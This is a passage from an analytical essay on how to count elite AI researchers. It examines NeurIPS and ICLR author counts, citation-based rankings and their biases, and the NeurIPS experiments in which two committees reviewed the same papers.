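They also report that the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers "in 2025" and China a net loss of 1,729. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the American share of the workforce as 34.2%, or about 3,500 of the 10,280 people traced. About 1,300 had American first degrees. The difference is close to 2,145, so a country's net figure is the number of people in the sample who work there minus the number who were undergraduates there, whenever they moved and not only in 2025.

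Another headline figure, the ratio of Chinese-origin researchers in America to American-origin researchers in China, fell from 46:1 in 2022 to 30:1 in 2025. If the 2022 sample was about the size of the 2019 one, the 2022 ratio can't have involved more than about three American-origin researchers in China, so one more or one fewer would have changed it substantially.

### Counting institutions instead of people

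AI World's *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) analysed every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025, rather than a sample, and counted the different institutions on each. If three people from Tsinghua and one from Google write a paper, each institution gets one point. If a single author lists a university and a company, both get a point. The total is therefore the number of times institutions appear on papers, not the number of people or papers.

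KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that Tsinghua came first on this measure, Google second and Peking University third. In the Carnegie Endowment ranking for the same conference, Peking University came first, Tsinghua second and South Korea's KAIST third, so Google was fourth at best. The difference may be because Google's researchers are less likely to keep a full history on OpenReview, or because they each write more papers.

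A similar analysis of ICLR 2026 by the computer scientist Dmytro Lopushanskyy shows how much a country's share can depend on the counting method. When he gave one point to every institution on a paper, mainland China had about 44% of the total among the top 50 institutions, and the United States about 32%. When he split the credit for each paper among its institutions, China had 28.1% and the United States 28.3%, as the South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* reports. Part of the drop may come from including institutions outside the top 50. Chinese papers may also list more institutions each, which would raise China's share under the first method. Tsinghua had 332 papers when any author counted and 174 when only the first author did.

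### A "version 3.0" to reject

A website with the domain name archivemacropolo has a page titled *The Global AI Talent Tracker* and labelled "Version 3.0", the same number that Ma and Yang gave their edition. The page is not reliable enough for analysts to use. Its makers claim that it covers 4,622 unique researchers and 9,087 papers from NeurIPS 2024, ICML 2024 and ICLR 2025. That would be about one researcher for every two papers, yet NeurIPS 2023 alone had more than 13,000 authors. The makers say they left out purely industrial authors where possible, but this can't plausibly explain so large a gap.

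Elsewhere, the page describes the same 4,622 people as authors at NeurIPS 2024 alone. Its paper counts are also wrong. It lists 2,891 papers for ICLR 2025, which accepted 3,704. It gives the share of China-trained researchers who work in China as 11%, down from 16% in 2019, but MacroPolo found 34% for 2019, and both analyses of NeurIPS 2025 found about 70%. Some of the other numbers look plausible, such as the 59% of researchers at American institutions, but that is MacroPolo's result for 2019, and the share had fallen to 42% by 2022.

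### Are these people the top 20%?

MacroPolo's label seems to come from the paper acceptance rate, which was 21.6% in 2019. The label doesn't hold for researchers, even when only those who submitted papers are counted. *Global AI Talent Flows* reports that 15,920 researchers submitted papers that year and about 5,000 had one accepted. That is 31%, higher than the share of papers accepted mainly because many researchers submit several.

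The label also stayed the same when the acceptance rate rose to 25.6% in 2022. People who submit to NeurIPS are only part of the field, so accepted authors could be a much smaller share of all AI researchers than of submitters. That share varies widely by country. The data company Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, 凤凰网 reports. If Ma and Yang's workplace shares hold for all 25,677 authors, about 10,400 of them work in China and 8,800 in the United States. NeurIPS authors would then make up about 20% of AI researchers in China and 63% of those in the United States.

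Digital Science's definition probably leaves out many Americans who publish at NeurIPS, perhaps because they work for companies, though it's possible that American researchers are instead much stronger on average. Either way, the label "top 20%" is not based on a measurement.

The narrower label has changed more. MacroPolo's 2018 study called the 113 oral authors the top 1%, while the most elite group in its 2022 edition was the top 2%. The 113 were about 3% of accepted authors in 2018. If accepted authors were 31% of those who submitted, as in 2019, the oral authors were about 0.9% of submitters, so "top 1%" was a fair description. At NeurIPS 2025, however, orals made up 0.4% of submissions, and orals and spotlights together made up 3.5%. An analyst who wanted a "top 2%" for that year would need a new rule and couldn't compare the result with earlier years.

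### From shares to growth

The share of authors with Chinese first degrees rose from 29% to 47% and then to 57%, but these shares are compatible with almost any growth rate in the number of such authors, including a negative one. If NeurIPS had the same number of authors in 2022 as in 2019, the number with Chinese first degrees rose by 62% and the number of others fell by a quarter. If the total doubled, the first group more than tripled and the second grew by half. In both cases, the ratio of the first group to the second rose by a factor of about 2.2 over those three years. The third year's share allows another comparison of this kind but doesn't provide a total either.

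One of the older studies, MacroPolo (2019), found that about 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees had papers at NeurIPS in 2009 and nearly 1,000 a decade later. They made up 14% of all authors in 2009 and a quarter in 2018, according to MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem*. Dividing 100 by 14% gives about 700 authors in 2009. The total for 2018 was about 3,900, so the number of NeurIPS authors grew roughly 5.5-fold in nine years, or 21% a year. The China-trained group grew by about 29% a year and everyone else by about 19%. Because the 2009 figures are rounded, the overall growth rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 22%.

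Growth then sped up. The number of authors rose from 3,900 to 25,677 in 2025, an average of 31% a year. The 2025 total covers 5,823 papers, 533 more than the main track, so it presumably includes side tracks. Scaling it down in proportion lowers the growth rate to about 29%. Larger teams account for part of the rise, with about 3.5 distinct authors per accepted paper in 2019 and 4.4 in 2025.

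## Ranking researchers by citations

An author count gives equal weight to someone whose paper changed the field and someone whose paper hardly anybody read. Citations, the references that later papers make to earlier ones, can distinguish between them. In Ma and colleagues' data, ICLR papers from 2014 to 2024 had an average of 230 citations but a median of only 35, because a small number of heavily cited papers pull up the average.

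A citation ranking can identify a much smaller group than everyone with an accepted paper. But whoever compiles it has to decide which papers are about AI, how long to wait for citations, how to compare different fields and years, how to credit co-authors, and where to set the cutoff. These decisions can drastically change the ranking.

### Three researchers, three rankings

Suppose that each of three researchers has written one well-known paper.

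| Researcher | Age of paper | Authors | Total citations | Fractional citations | Citations per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novak | 10 years | 20 | **6,000** | 300 | 600 |
| Ibarra | 10 years | 2 | 2,000 | **1,000** | 200 |
| Kaur | 2 years | 4 | 1,600 | 400 | **800** |

Novak leads on total citations, Ibarra on citations per author, and Kaur on citations per year. Dividing total citations by both the number of authors and the age of the paper gives Kaur 200, Ibarra 100 and Novak 30, the reverse of the order by total citations.

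Each of these rankings can mislead. The total favours old papers and large teams. The fractional figure gives Novak credit for a twentieth of the work, though Novak may have led the project. The yearly figure will hold only if Kaur's paper stays as popular as it is now, and the paper may be forgotten in five years.

### Which papers are about AI

A list-maker can take every paper from a chosen set of AI journals and conferences, or search a general database for AI papers, which is harder than it sounds. *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) compares four ways to find AI papers in a set of 72 million published since 2010. It was written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University.

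One method of identifying AI papers searched titles and abstracts for 139 English and Chinese keywords, and another used a database's subject labels. A third used a language model trained on the categories that authors and volunteer editors assign to papers on the preprint site arXiv. The last grouped papers by their citation links and counted a whole group as AI if most of its papers seemed to be about AI. Together the four methods identified 5 million papers, but only about 595,000 appeared in all four sets.

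Schoeberl and colleagues also tested the methods on papers from top AI conferences, nearly all of which should count as AI research. The subject labels found 44% of them, the keywords 50%, the citation groups 76% and the language model 81%. The language model's figure is inflated because it had trained on many of the same papers. The papers it missed included a NeurIPS 2018 paper on optimisation in networks. A theorist who writes mostly papers like that could drop out of a ranking even if their citations had not fallen.

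Changing vocabulary is a further problem for a series covering decades. Schoeberl and colleagues warn that the typical AI terms of 2022 differ from those of 2012. A modern keyword list will probably miss more of the older papers, which would make AI seem to have grown faster than it did. The language model has a similar weakness, since papers in arXiv's AI categories only began to appear around 2010. A fixed set of conferences avoids the vocabulary problem but leaves out work from before those conferences existed.

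### How long to wait

Nearly half of the papers at IJCAI 2024 received no citations in their first year, according to Ma and colleagues. Across all IJCAI papers from 2014 to 2024, only 3.7% had none. Most papers are eventually cited, so a ranking by citations will undervalue researchers whose best work is recent.

Total citations favour long careers. In CSET's *Voices of Innovation*, Sara Abdulla and Husanjot Chahal used publications and citations from 2010 to 2021 to identify 217 leading AI researchers in the United States. By 2022, about 61% of the men and 72% of the women in this group were late in their careers or had retired.

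Older papers have had more time to collect citations, so analysts usually count only the citations each paper received in a fixed window, such as its first three years. This method can't yet rank papers less than three years old. NeurIPS accepted about 17,000 main-track papers from 2024 to 2026 combined, compared with roughly 20,000 in all earlier years. A three-year window would therefore leave out almost half of the conference's main-track papers, all from the years in which forecasters most want to know how fast the field is growing.

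A short window also favours subjects in which people mostly cite new work. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) compared recent papers on reward models, which score an AI system's answers during training, with papers on metrics for evaluating generated text. In the reward-model papers, 62% of references were to work less than two years old, compared with 47% in the metrics papers. With a two-year window, a researcher working on reward models could therefore score considerably higher than an equally influential one working on metrics.

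Analysts can avoid waiting for citations to accumulate by ranking each year's papers separately. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) does this by listing the hundred most-cited AI papers from each year. China had 33 of them in 2021 and 41 in 2024. The 2024 papers are compared only with one another, so being newer doesn't put them at a disadvantage. Their ranking is less reliable, though, because it depends on fewer citations, and papers from January have had more time to collect them than papers from December.

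### Citation inflation

Citations are much easier to get than they used to be, so a fixed bar, such as a hundred citations on one paper, is not a consistent standard for every year since 1956.

One reason is that papers now cite more work. Rangarajan and Krishnan found that the average NeurIPS paper had about 11 references in 1987 and 61 in 2022, before a slight fall to 55 in 2024. Teams also tripled in size between 1987 and 2024. If a citation counts in full for every author on the cited paper, one paper's reference list now produces perhaps fifteen times as many citations to individual people as it did in 1987.

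The forum post *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* reports the same trend outside NeurIPS, with reference lists getting longer and teams getting larger between 1983 and 2023 at twelve long-running journals and conferences. Its author, who signs as Charlie, thinks researchers now need to know more before they can add anything new. A commenter blames changing habits, such as pressure on students to publish more papers. Under either explanation, a fixed number of citations becomes easier to reach.

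The growth of the field matters too, though less simply. Suppose that AI papers cite only one another, that each has *R* references and that all of these are to work published *a* years earlier. If the number of papers grows at a rate *g* per year, there are (1 + *g*)^*a* citing papers for each paper they can cite, so

average citations per paper = *R* × (1 + *g*)^*a*.

In a field where each paper has 11 references and the number of papers published each year doesn't grow, the average paper gets 11 citations. In a field where each paper has 55 references, the number of papers grows 25% a year, and citations come four years after publication, the average is about 134. A paper with 100 citations would be extraordinary in the first field and below average in the second.

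In the formula, the average number of citations per paper rises over time only if reference lists get longer (*R*), growth speeds up (*g*) or the delay changes (*a*). Steady growth alone does not raise it. AI has had longer reference lists and, judging by the number of NeurIPS authors, faster growth. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that citation counts rose steadily between 2000 and 2024 in all five subfields it covered, but that rise alone is weak evidence that the work got better.

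Analysts usually correct for citation inflation by normalising. They either divide a paper's citations by the average for its field and year, so that a score of 2 means twice the average, or find its percentile among papers from the same field and year. Both methods also allow comparison between fields with different citation rates. The result still depends on how the analyst defines a field. For example, reward models and text metrics could count as one field or two.

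Normalising citations works well for comparing people, but it removes real progress along with inflation. If every paper published in 2024 were twice as good as its counterpart from 2014, the average score would still be 1 in both years. Counting the papers in the top 1% doesn't help, because that is always the same share of papers. Raw citations aren't a good alternative for forecasting, since they exaggerate the growth of the elite, while the method of normalising largely determines the growth it will show.

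Ma and colleagues tried to measure whether influence keeps up with the size of a conference. They divided the yearly growth in citations by the yearly growth in papers, so a result above 1 means citations per paper rose. In their abstract, they report that this ratio "consistently declines over time across all venues" and conclude that influence hasn't kept pace with expansion. In their results section, however, they report an average above 1 at every conference and conclude that expansion hasn't diluted influence.

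The averages overstate yearly growth in citations per paper, probably because they are arithmetic means. The NeurIPS average is 1.83. If citations per paper had risen by that factor every year for ten years, they would have grown more than 400-fold, yet Ma and colleagues describe NeurIPS's citation averages as comparatively stable. An arithmetic mean can show growth where there is none. For example, if citations per paper halve one year and double the next, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their arithmetic mean is 1.25, even though citations per paper are back where they started. A geometric mean, which multiplies the n ratios and takes the nth root, would correctly give 1.

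### Large teams, surveys and datasets

If every author gets full credit, a paper with twenty authors and 6,000 citations adds 120,000 citations to their combined totals. This puts some unexpected people near the top. CSET found that its leading researchers included a handful who had written only a few papers, perhaps during a master's degree, but were named on very highly cited industry papers.

Fractional counting divides a paper's credit among its authors, so large teams don't multiply it. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI, 2024) uses it to compare countries and institutions, and splits an author's share again if they list more than one institution. But a student who helped briefly on a ten-author paper with 50,000 citations would still have 5,000 fractional citations, more than most professors ever get.

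The information company Clarivate uses a blunter rule for its yearly list of highly cited researchers in all sciences, ignoring papers with more than 30 authors, according to its *Highly Cited Researchers 2026* (2026). That may be sensible in medicine or physics, but in AI it would exclude the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 31 authors and is one of the most influential of its decade.

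Another option is the *h*-index, the largest number *h* such that a person has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. A single famous paper can add only 1 to it, so a student who co-wrote one would not rank highly for that alone. The *h*-index instead favors the heads of large laboratories, who can build up a high score by adding their names to every paper their laboratory produces.

Who counts as a top researcher depends heavily on the measure. For CSET, Abdulla and Chahal made three lists of a hundred American-based researchers, ranked by number of papers, citations and *h*-index. The lists contained 217 different people, so at least 134 of them were on only one. Industry employed 61 of the hundred most-cited researchers, more than on the other two lists combined. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) also links large companies to citations, and reports that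 the papers they fund are more insular and biased towards recent work. A citation ranking may therefore partly measure whether a researcher has a large company's backing.

Citation counts also depend on the kind of paper. According to Clarivate, reviews, which summarise other people's research, get four or five times as many citations on average as ordinary articles. The company looks for people with an unusually high share of reviews for their field, and favours original research. Datasets probably have a similar advantage, because everyone who trains or tests a system on one is supposed to cite it. An analyst could leave out reviews and datasets, but people who make good datasets may well belong among the top researchers, because a good dataset can do more for a field than most new algorithms.

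### Where actual lists draw the line

The best-known recent list of AI researchers comes from Dongbi Data and an office of the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO). *Global talent dynamics shifting at an unprecedented rapidity* (Cheng, 2025) describes Dongbi as a Chinese company founded by young scientists from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The two organisations analysed 96,961 papers from 2015 to 2024 and released the results in July 2025, according to *报告解码近十年AI科研演进与产业脉动* (Zhao, 2025).

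A top hundred was chosen from nearly 200,000 researchers, or about one in 2,000. Peng reports in *Meet some of the Chinese AI scientists* that the selection used both paper and citation counts, and that the hundred were not ranked individually. Fifty worked in China and 20 in the United States. CSET's lists show that paper counts and citation counts can favour quite different people, so weighting them differently could have changed many of the names.

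Clarivate starts with papers from an eleven-year period that rank in the top 1% by citations for their field and year. *Evolving Benchmarks* (2025), a University of Hong Kong blog post, explains that a candidate must pass one threshold for the number of such papers and another for total citations. Clarivate's staff then check the candidates for signs of misconduct and narrow influence. Clarivate doesn't set the number of places on its list in advance.

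Clarivate's procedure is more careful than most, but it's nearly useless for AI. The company has no AI category, and its 2026 list has only 118 awards for all of computer science. More importantly, Clarivate takes its papers from two journal indexes (*Evaluation and selection*, 2025), so someone who published only at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR could not make the list, however often their work was cited.

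The *Country Activity Tracker*, a public dashboard from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), also uses CSET's data to show the ten most-cited AI authors in each country. It includes only authors with at least five articles in the past ten years. It ranks them by citations to work they did in that country, so one person can be in the top ten for both the United States and Japan. ETO warns against using the tracker to research individuals because the data on them may contain errors and gaps.

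*Artificial Intelligence Knowledge Supply Chain* (2024), a study from the University of Virginia's National Security Data and Policy Institute (NSDPI), counts everyone who has published in one of fifteen leading AI venues as a "top" researcher, regardless of citations.

| Maker | Who can appear | Basis for selection | Who gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dongbi Data and UNIDO | Authors of 96,961 AI papers, 2015–2024 | Papers and citations | 100 people |
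| Clarivate, 2026 | Authors of top-1% journal papers from the past 11 years | Number of such papers, and citations | Those above both thresholds who pass the checks |
| CSET | Authors of AI papers at US institutions, 2010–2021 | Papers, citations or *h*-index | 100 people on each measure |
| ETO | Authors with at least five articles in ten years | Citations to work done in the country | 10 people per country |
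| NSDPI | AI researchers worldwide | Publication in one of fifteen venues | Everyone who qualifies |

The lists from Dongbi, CSET and ETO have a fixed length, so they can't show growth. The AI 2000 list from AMiner, a Chinese academic search service, has the same limitation. NSDPI's group can grow, but it is open to the same questions about acceptance standards as any count of conference authors. None of the five gives forecasters a ready-made yearly count of people doing outstanding AI research.

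### Self-citation and gaming

About a tenth of citations are to the citing author's own work, according to research by Molly King and colleagues that CSET mentions. Much of this is legitimate, because researchers build on their earlier work. But between 1990 and 2011, men cited themselves 70% more often than women did, so even legitimate self-citation can bias a ranking toward men.

Analysts can easily remove self-citations, but groups of people who agree to cite one another are harder to deal with. Clarivate treats it as a sign of narrow influence when more than half of a researcher's citations come from co-authors. A strict limit on such citations could exclude some of the most original researchers, because the few people who start a new field also tend to work together and cite one another.

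The worst documented case is in mathematics. Clarivate dropped the subject from its list for 2023 and 2024, according to Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers* (2025). One topic had come to dominate the category, and David Pendlebury, Clarivate's head of research analysis, thought it had "all the markings of people gaming". Mathematics was vulnerable partly because it produces relatively few papers, so a small group could have a large effect. Narrow subfields of AI may be vulnerable for the same reason, though this is not evidence that anyone has manipulated them.

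Across all subjects, Clarivate excluded 500 people from its list over integrity concerns in 2022, 1,000 in 2023, more than 2,000 in 2024 and 2,400 in 2025. The 2025 total is about one exclusion for every three people who made the list. Retraction Watch reports that 432 of the 2,400 had published implausibly many papers. Clarivate applied its checks more widely and consistently in 2025, so cheating didn't necessarily become five times as common.

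Stricter checks probably make each year's list better, but they also make it harder to compare with earlier ones. About 70% of the people on Clarivate's list usually return the following year. In 2025 only 60% did, and Clarivate says the new checks made room for people whom others had overshadowed. In 2026 it began to judge extreme output by the norms of each field, which let in more clinical researchers. Both changes altered who counted as highly cited, even though the quality of the researchers' work had not changed.

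## Testing whether acceptance marks quality

Every count of conference authors relies on acceptance at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR as a sign of strong work. NeurIPS tested this in 2014 and again in 2021 by having two separate committees judge the same papers. The committees would make the same choices if acceptance depended only on the papers, and would agree no more often than chance if it depended only on luck.

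### Two committees for the same papers

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the experiment they ran as programme chairs in 2014. They picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and split the reviewers into two random groups. They divided the area chairs by hand, so that both groups would have the right expertise. Authors answered each set of reviews separately. Four papers dropped out, and the committees reached these decisions on the other 166:

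| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Most of their agreement was about which papers to reject. Committee 1 accepted 43 papers, and Committee 2 accepted only 22 of them, so a different committee would have replaced about half of the programme. Because so few papers were involved, Cortes and Lawrence think the share of accepted papers that a second committee would also accept could be anywhere from 38% to a little over 60%.

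The 2021 experiment was about five times as large. Beygelzimer and colleagues compared two committees' decisions on 882 papers, and neither committee knew that another was reviewing the same papers. One committee accepted 206 and the other 195, with 99 in common. They disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%, compared with the 35% expected from random choices at the same acceptance rate. As in 2014, about half of the accepted papers would have changed with a different committee. Submissions had grown more than fivefold since 2014, yet decisions were no less consistent.

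Many of the disagreements were minor. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the chairs about papers that had divided the committees, the chairs answered 48% of the time that the paper could have gone either way. But on 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous and reached opposite decisions. The experiment may have exaggerated the disagreement somewhat, because some authors wrote careful replies only for the copy with better scores.

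More careful reviewing would probably not remove all of the inconsistency. Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 review score into three parts:

score = *f* + *b* + *e*.

Here *f* is the part of a score that all of a paper's reviewers share, *b* is how generous the reviewer is, and *e* is that reviewer's own opinion of the paper. With *b* removed, the other two parts had almost equal variances, 1.28 and 1.27, so about half of the remaining variation in scores came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers didn't share. Even co-authors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better, according to a survey that Beygelzimer and colleagues ran alongside their experiment.

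### Why a smaller elite is harder to pick

The committees agreed even less about orals and spotlights, so counting only those papers would not solve the problem. In 2021 one committee chose 29 of the papers for talks or spotlights and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues also worked out what would have happened under other cut-offs, using the area chairs' notes on which papers they would have moved up or down.

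| Papers counted as chosen | Share of all papers | Chosen papers the other committee would leave out | The same, if committees chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers plus the nearest misses | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |
| Accepted papers | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Accepted papers minus the weakest posters | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |

Luck matters most for papers near the cut-off. When a conference accepts a quarter of its submissions, some of the accepted papers are so far above the cut-off that they would get in even with unlucky reviews. Almost all of the papers in a 3% selection are only just above the cut-off, with many nearly equal papers just below it. A paper that makes the top 3% has usually had both merit and favourable reviewers, and a second committee may rate it lower.

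The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.586, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relation. A rough calculation shows how much of the committees' disagreement this explains. If scores follow a bell curve and each committee simply takes its highest-scoring papers, two committees that each accept 22.7% would have about 51% of their choices in common, close to the actual 49%. Two committees that each pick 3.1% would have about 25% in common, or roughly seven papers, while the real committees had three.

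That shortfall could be chance, but Beygelzimer and colleagues offer a likely reason for it. The chairs choose talks partly for their interest to a broad audience. At NeurIPS 2024, for example, one oral had an average score of 5.5 and one poster had 7.5, according to Paper Copilot. Scores still matter. In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran and colleagues (2025) report that orals at ICLR averaged 7.74 and posters 6.26.

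In 2021, the two committees made 54 oral or spotlight choices between them, and in 26 of those cases (48%) the other committee rejected the paper. For posters, the figure was 177 out of 347 (51%). Selection for an oral or spotlight was therefore hardly better evidence than selection for a poster that a second committee would accept the paper. With only 54 cases, however, the true rejection rate for orals and spotlights could be as low as 35%, which would make them meaningfully better evidence than posters.

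The 2014 experiment is too small to settle the matter. *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (Lawrence, 2024) lists 20 orals and 62 spotlights for the whole conference that year, so the experiment's tenth of the submissions would have contained about eight of these. For now, there is little reason to think, as MacroPolo's labels suggest, that oral authors are the top 1% or 2% of researchers.

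### Do reviewers choose the papers that matter?

Two committees could agree and still both choose badly, for instance if both favoured papers with long reference lists. Cortes and Lawrence therefore looked up how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers in the seven years since. They put citations on a logarithmic scale so that a few famous papers wouldn't dominate. The correlation between review scores and citations was 0.05 among accepted papers, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace. They concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. One rejected paper now has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

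The figure for accepted papers understates what reviewers know. With the low-scoring papers removed, the remaining scores are close together, and luck accounts for more of the differences between them. A correlation across all submissions avoids this problem, but acceptance itself may raise citations. Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020), in *An Open Review of OpenReview*, found a correlation between scores and citations of 0.46 for all ICLR 2020 submissions, but only 0.17 among posters and about zero among spotlights and among orals. They attribute most of the 0.46 to the publicity that accepted papers get. Accepted papers may also be better, and citations alone can't separate the two explanations.

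More recent results are mixed. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) reports a weak positive correlation for accepted papers at most conferences and a negligible one at NeurIPS. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports that among 126 papers, the ten that human reviewers scored highest included five of the 13 most cited, when about one would be expected by chance. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

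Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, compared how well authors' rankings of their own papers and reviewers' scores predicted citations. They asked people with several submissions to ICML 2023 to rank their own papers, then counted citations over the following 16 months. Among authors with more than one accepted paper, the papers they ranked highest averaged 27.4 citations and those they ranked lowest averaged 13.8. Dividing the same authors' papers by review score instead gave averages of 25.6 and 17.6, a difference that could be due to chance.

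A single paper with 979 citations accounts for much of the gap between the two methods. Its authors had ranked it first, but the reviewers gave it a 5 and it became a poster. If each of the 280 authors contributed one paper to each group, leaving this one out would lower the average for the low-scored papers from 17.6 to about 14. Review scores would then have done roughly as well as the authors' own rankings. But leaving out the most influential paper in the sample would be odd when measuring top talent, and a count of authors with oral presentations would have missed it. ICML had rejected seven of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations.

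Conferences' other honours are also imperfect measures of quality. *Do top conferences contain well cited papers or junk?* (2019) reports that the median oral at CVPR 2008 had more than twice as many citations as the median poster, though both groups included rarely cited and highly cited papers. *CausalCite* (2023) compares awards with an estimate of each paper's later influence. The correlation was 0.35 for best-paper awards, which committees give when a paper is new, and 0.64 for test-of-time awards, which they give years later.

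Reviewers may be looking for something other than influence. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) analysed ICLR from 2017 to 2025 and found essentially no relation between reviewers' judgements and how far a paper later changed the field's direction. One suggested explanation is that conferences select for rigour, immediate contribution and fit. Those are reasonable criteria, but MacroPolo chose NeurIPS authors because it expected them to make breakthroughs. There is much better evidence that acceptance screens out weak work than that it identifies people who will make breakthroughs.

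### Has selection become less reliable?

Luck in acceptance decisions would do little harm to an estimate of growth if it stayed constant, but more if it increased, because an acceptance in 2027 would then be weaker evidence of quality than one in 2017. NeurIPS has not repeated its experiment since 2021, so the evidence for later years comes from ICLR, which publishes its reviewers' ratings.

Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, studied the ratings reviewers gave before discussion with authors. From 2023 to 2025, when ICLR used the same rating scale, the variance among ratings of the same paper fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05. But papers became harder to tell apart, because the estimated variance between papers fell by a third, from 0.73 to 0.49. The share of papers averaging at least 6, just above the acceptance threshold, fell from 21% to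 13%. The number of such papers still rose from about 1,000 to 1,520, because the number of reviewed papers grew 2.4-fold.

The ratings don't reveal whether the new submissions were mostly mediocre or reviewers had become reluctant to give high marks. They also don't show how many good papers ICLR rejected. For that, Arbuzov and colleagues used a simulation. Each simulated paper has a quality drawn from a bell curve with a variance of 1, and each review equals that quality plus a random error with variance *v*. Two reviews of the same paper then have a correlation of

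1 / (1 + *v*).

Arbuzov and colleagues estimated *v* from each year's real ratings. The estimate rose from 2.73 in 2023 to 4.21 in 2027, which lowers the correlation from 0.27 to 0.19. Their simulated conference has no discussion or area chairs. It accepts the 32% of papers with the highest average ratings and breaks ties at random. A paper "belongs" if its quality is in the top 32%.

| ICLR | Papers with ratings | Accepted papers that belong | Accepted papers that a rerun would accept again | Papers in the top tenth that are rejected |
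|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 67.5% | 56.4% | 13% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 65.7% | 54.3% | 15% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 64.8% | 53.6% | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 63.9% | 52.4% | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 58.5% | 47.0% | 25% |

Accepting papers at random in a rerun would select 32% of the papers on the list, so even the 2027 result is well above chance. "Quality" here means whatever judgments a paper's reviewers share, including any prejudices.

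The decline up to 2026 is small but steady. The sharp drop in 2027 has more to do with how ICLR reviewed the papers than with the papers themselves. Submissions more than doubled, perhaps partly because AI tools make papers easier to write. ICLR replaced its six-level rating scale with a four-level one, and papers had about 3.1 reviews each instead of 3.9. The share of papers that belong fell by 5.4 points between 2026 and 2027, and these two changes account for 4.7 of them. The ratings also come from 6 November, early in the discussion period and before ICLR had decided which papers to accept, so some reviews may have arrived later.

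Tran and colleagues estimated that the chance of an accepted ICLR paper being accepted again fell from 75% in 2017 to 66% in 2020. In 2020 ICLR also used a four-level scale and had about three reviews per paper, which may explain part of the decline. These percentages aren't comparable with those of Arbuzov and colleagues, who used a different method.

*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) is less pessimistic. It analyses final ratings from 2017 to 2025, after reviewers had read one another's comments and the authors' replies. In Huang's simulations, a second committee would have changed the decision on 20–25% of papers, with no reliable trend over time. Disagreement seemed to rise in one version of the analysis, but most of the rise disappeared once Huang accounted for the increase in withdrawals.

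The two results are compatible, because ratings converge during discussion. In 2025 reviewers raised 30% of their ratings on the papers that reached a decision and lowered only 1.5%, and the low ratings moved most. This makes a paper's reviewers agree with one another, but not necessarily with another set of reviewers. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the two committees' scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 afterwards. The first-round ratings are therefore probably better for identifying a trend. They suggest that ICLR's selection became a little less reliable between 2023 and 2026, and the figures for 2027 are too provisional to add much.

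### From papers to people

People who submit more papers are more likely to appear on an author list, and this helps weak researchers more than strong ones. Suppose that a strong researcher's papers each have a 60% chance of acceptance and a weak researcher's have 20%. If each submits one paper, the strong one is three times as likely to appear on the author list. With *n* independent submissions, the chance of at least one acceptance is

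1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*,

where *p* is the chance for each paper. For five submissions this gives 99% for the strong researcher and 67% for the weak one. Most of the difference between them has gone.

The table applies this to an imaginary field of 100 strong and 900 weak researchers.

| Submissions per person | Accepted papers needed to count | Strong researchers counted | Weak researchers counted | Total | Share who are strong |
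|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60 | 180 | 240 | 25% |
| 5 | 1 | 99 | 605 | 704 | 14% |
| 5 | 2 | 91 | 236 | 327 | 28% |
| 5 | 3 | 68 | 52 | 120 | 57% |

When everyone goes from one submission to five, the count almost triples, and nearly all of the people it gains are weak.

Few researchers submit that much. At ICML 2023, Su and colleagues found that 4,505 of the 18,535 authors, or 24%, had more than one submission, but 77% of submissions had at least one such author. Resubmitting a rejected paper also raises its chance of being counted when an analyst pools several conferences. A paper with a 20% chance each time has a 49% chance of getting in somewhere after three attempts. Such resubmission seems to have been uncommon a decade ago. Of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence traced only 61 to ICML, ICLR or a later NeurIPS, though they couldn't trace every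 paper and ICLR was still small.

Unlike volume, unreliable reviewing changes who is on the list much more than how long the list is. The two NeurIPS committees of 2021 accepted 206 and 195 papers, but about half of the papers on each list were different. A wrongly rejected paper leaves a place for a weaker one, which lowers the list's quality but barely changes its length. Someone who wants only to measure the size of the elite can therefore tolerate many such errors, since they roughly cancel.

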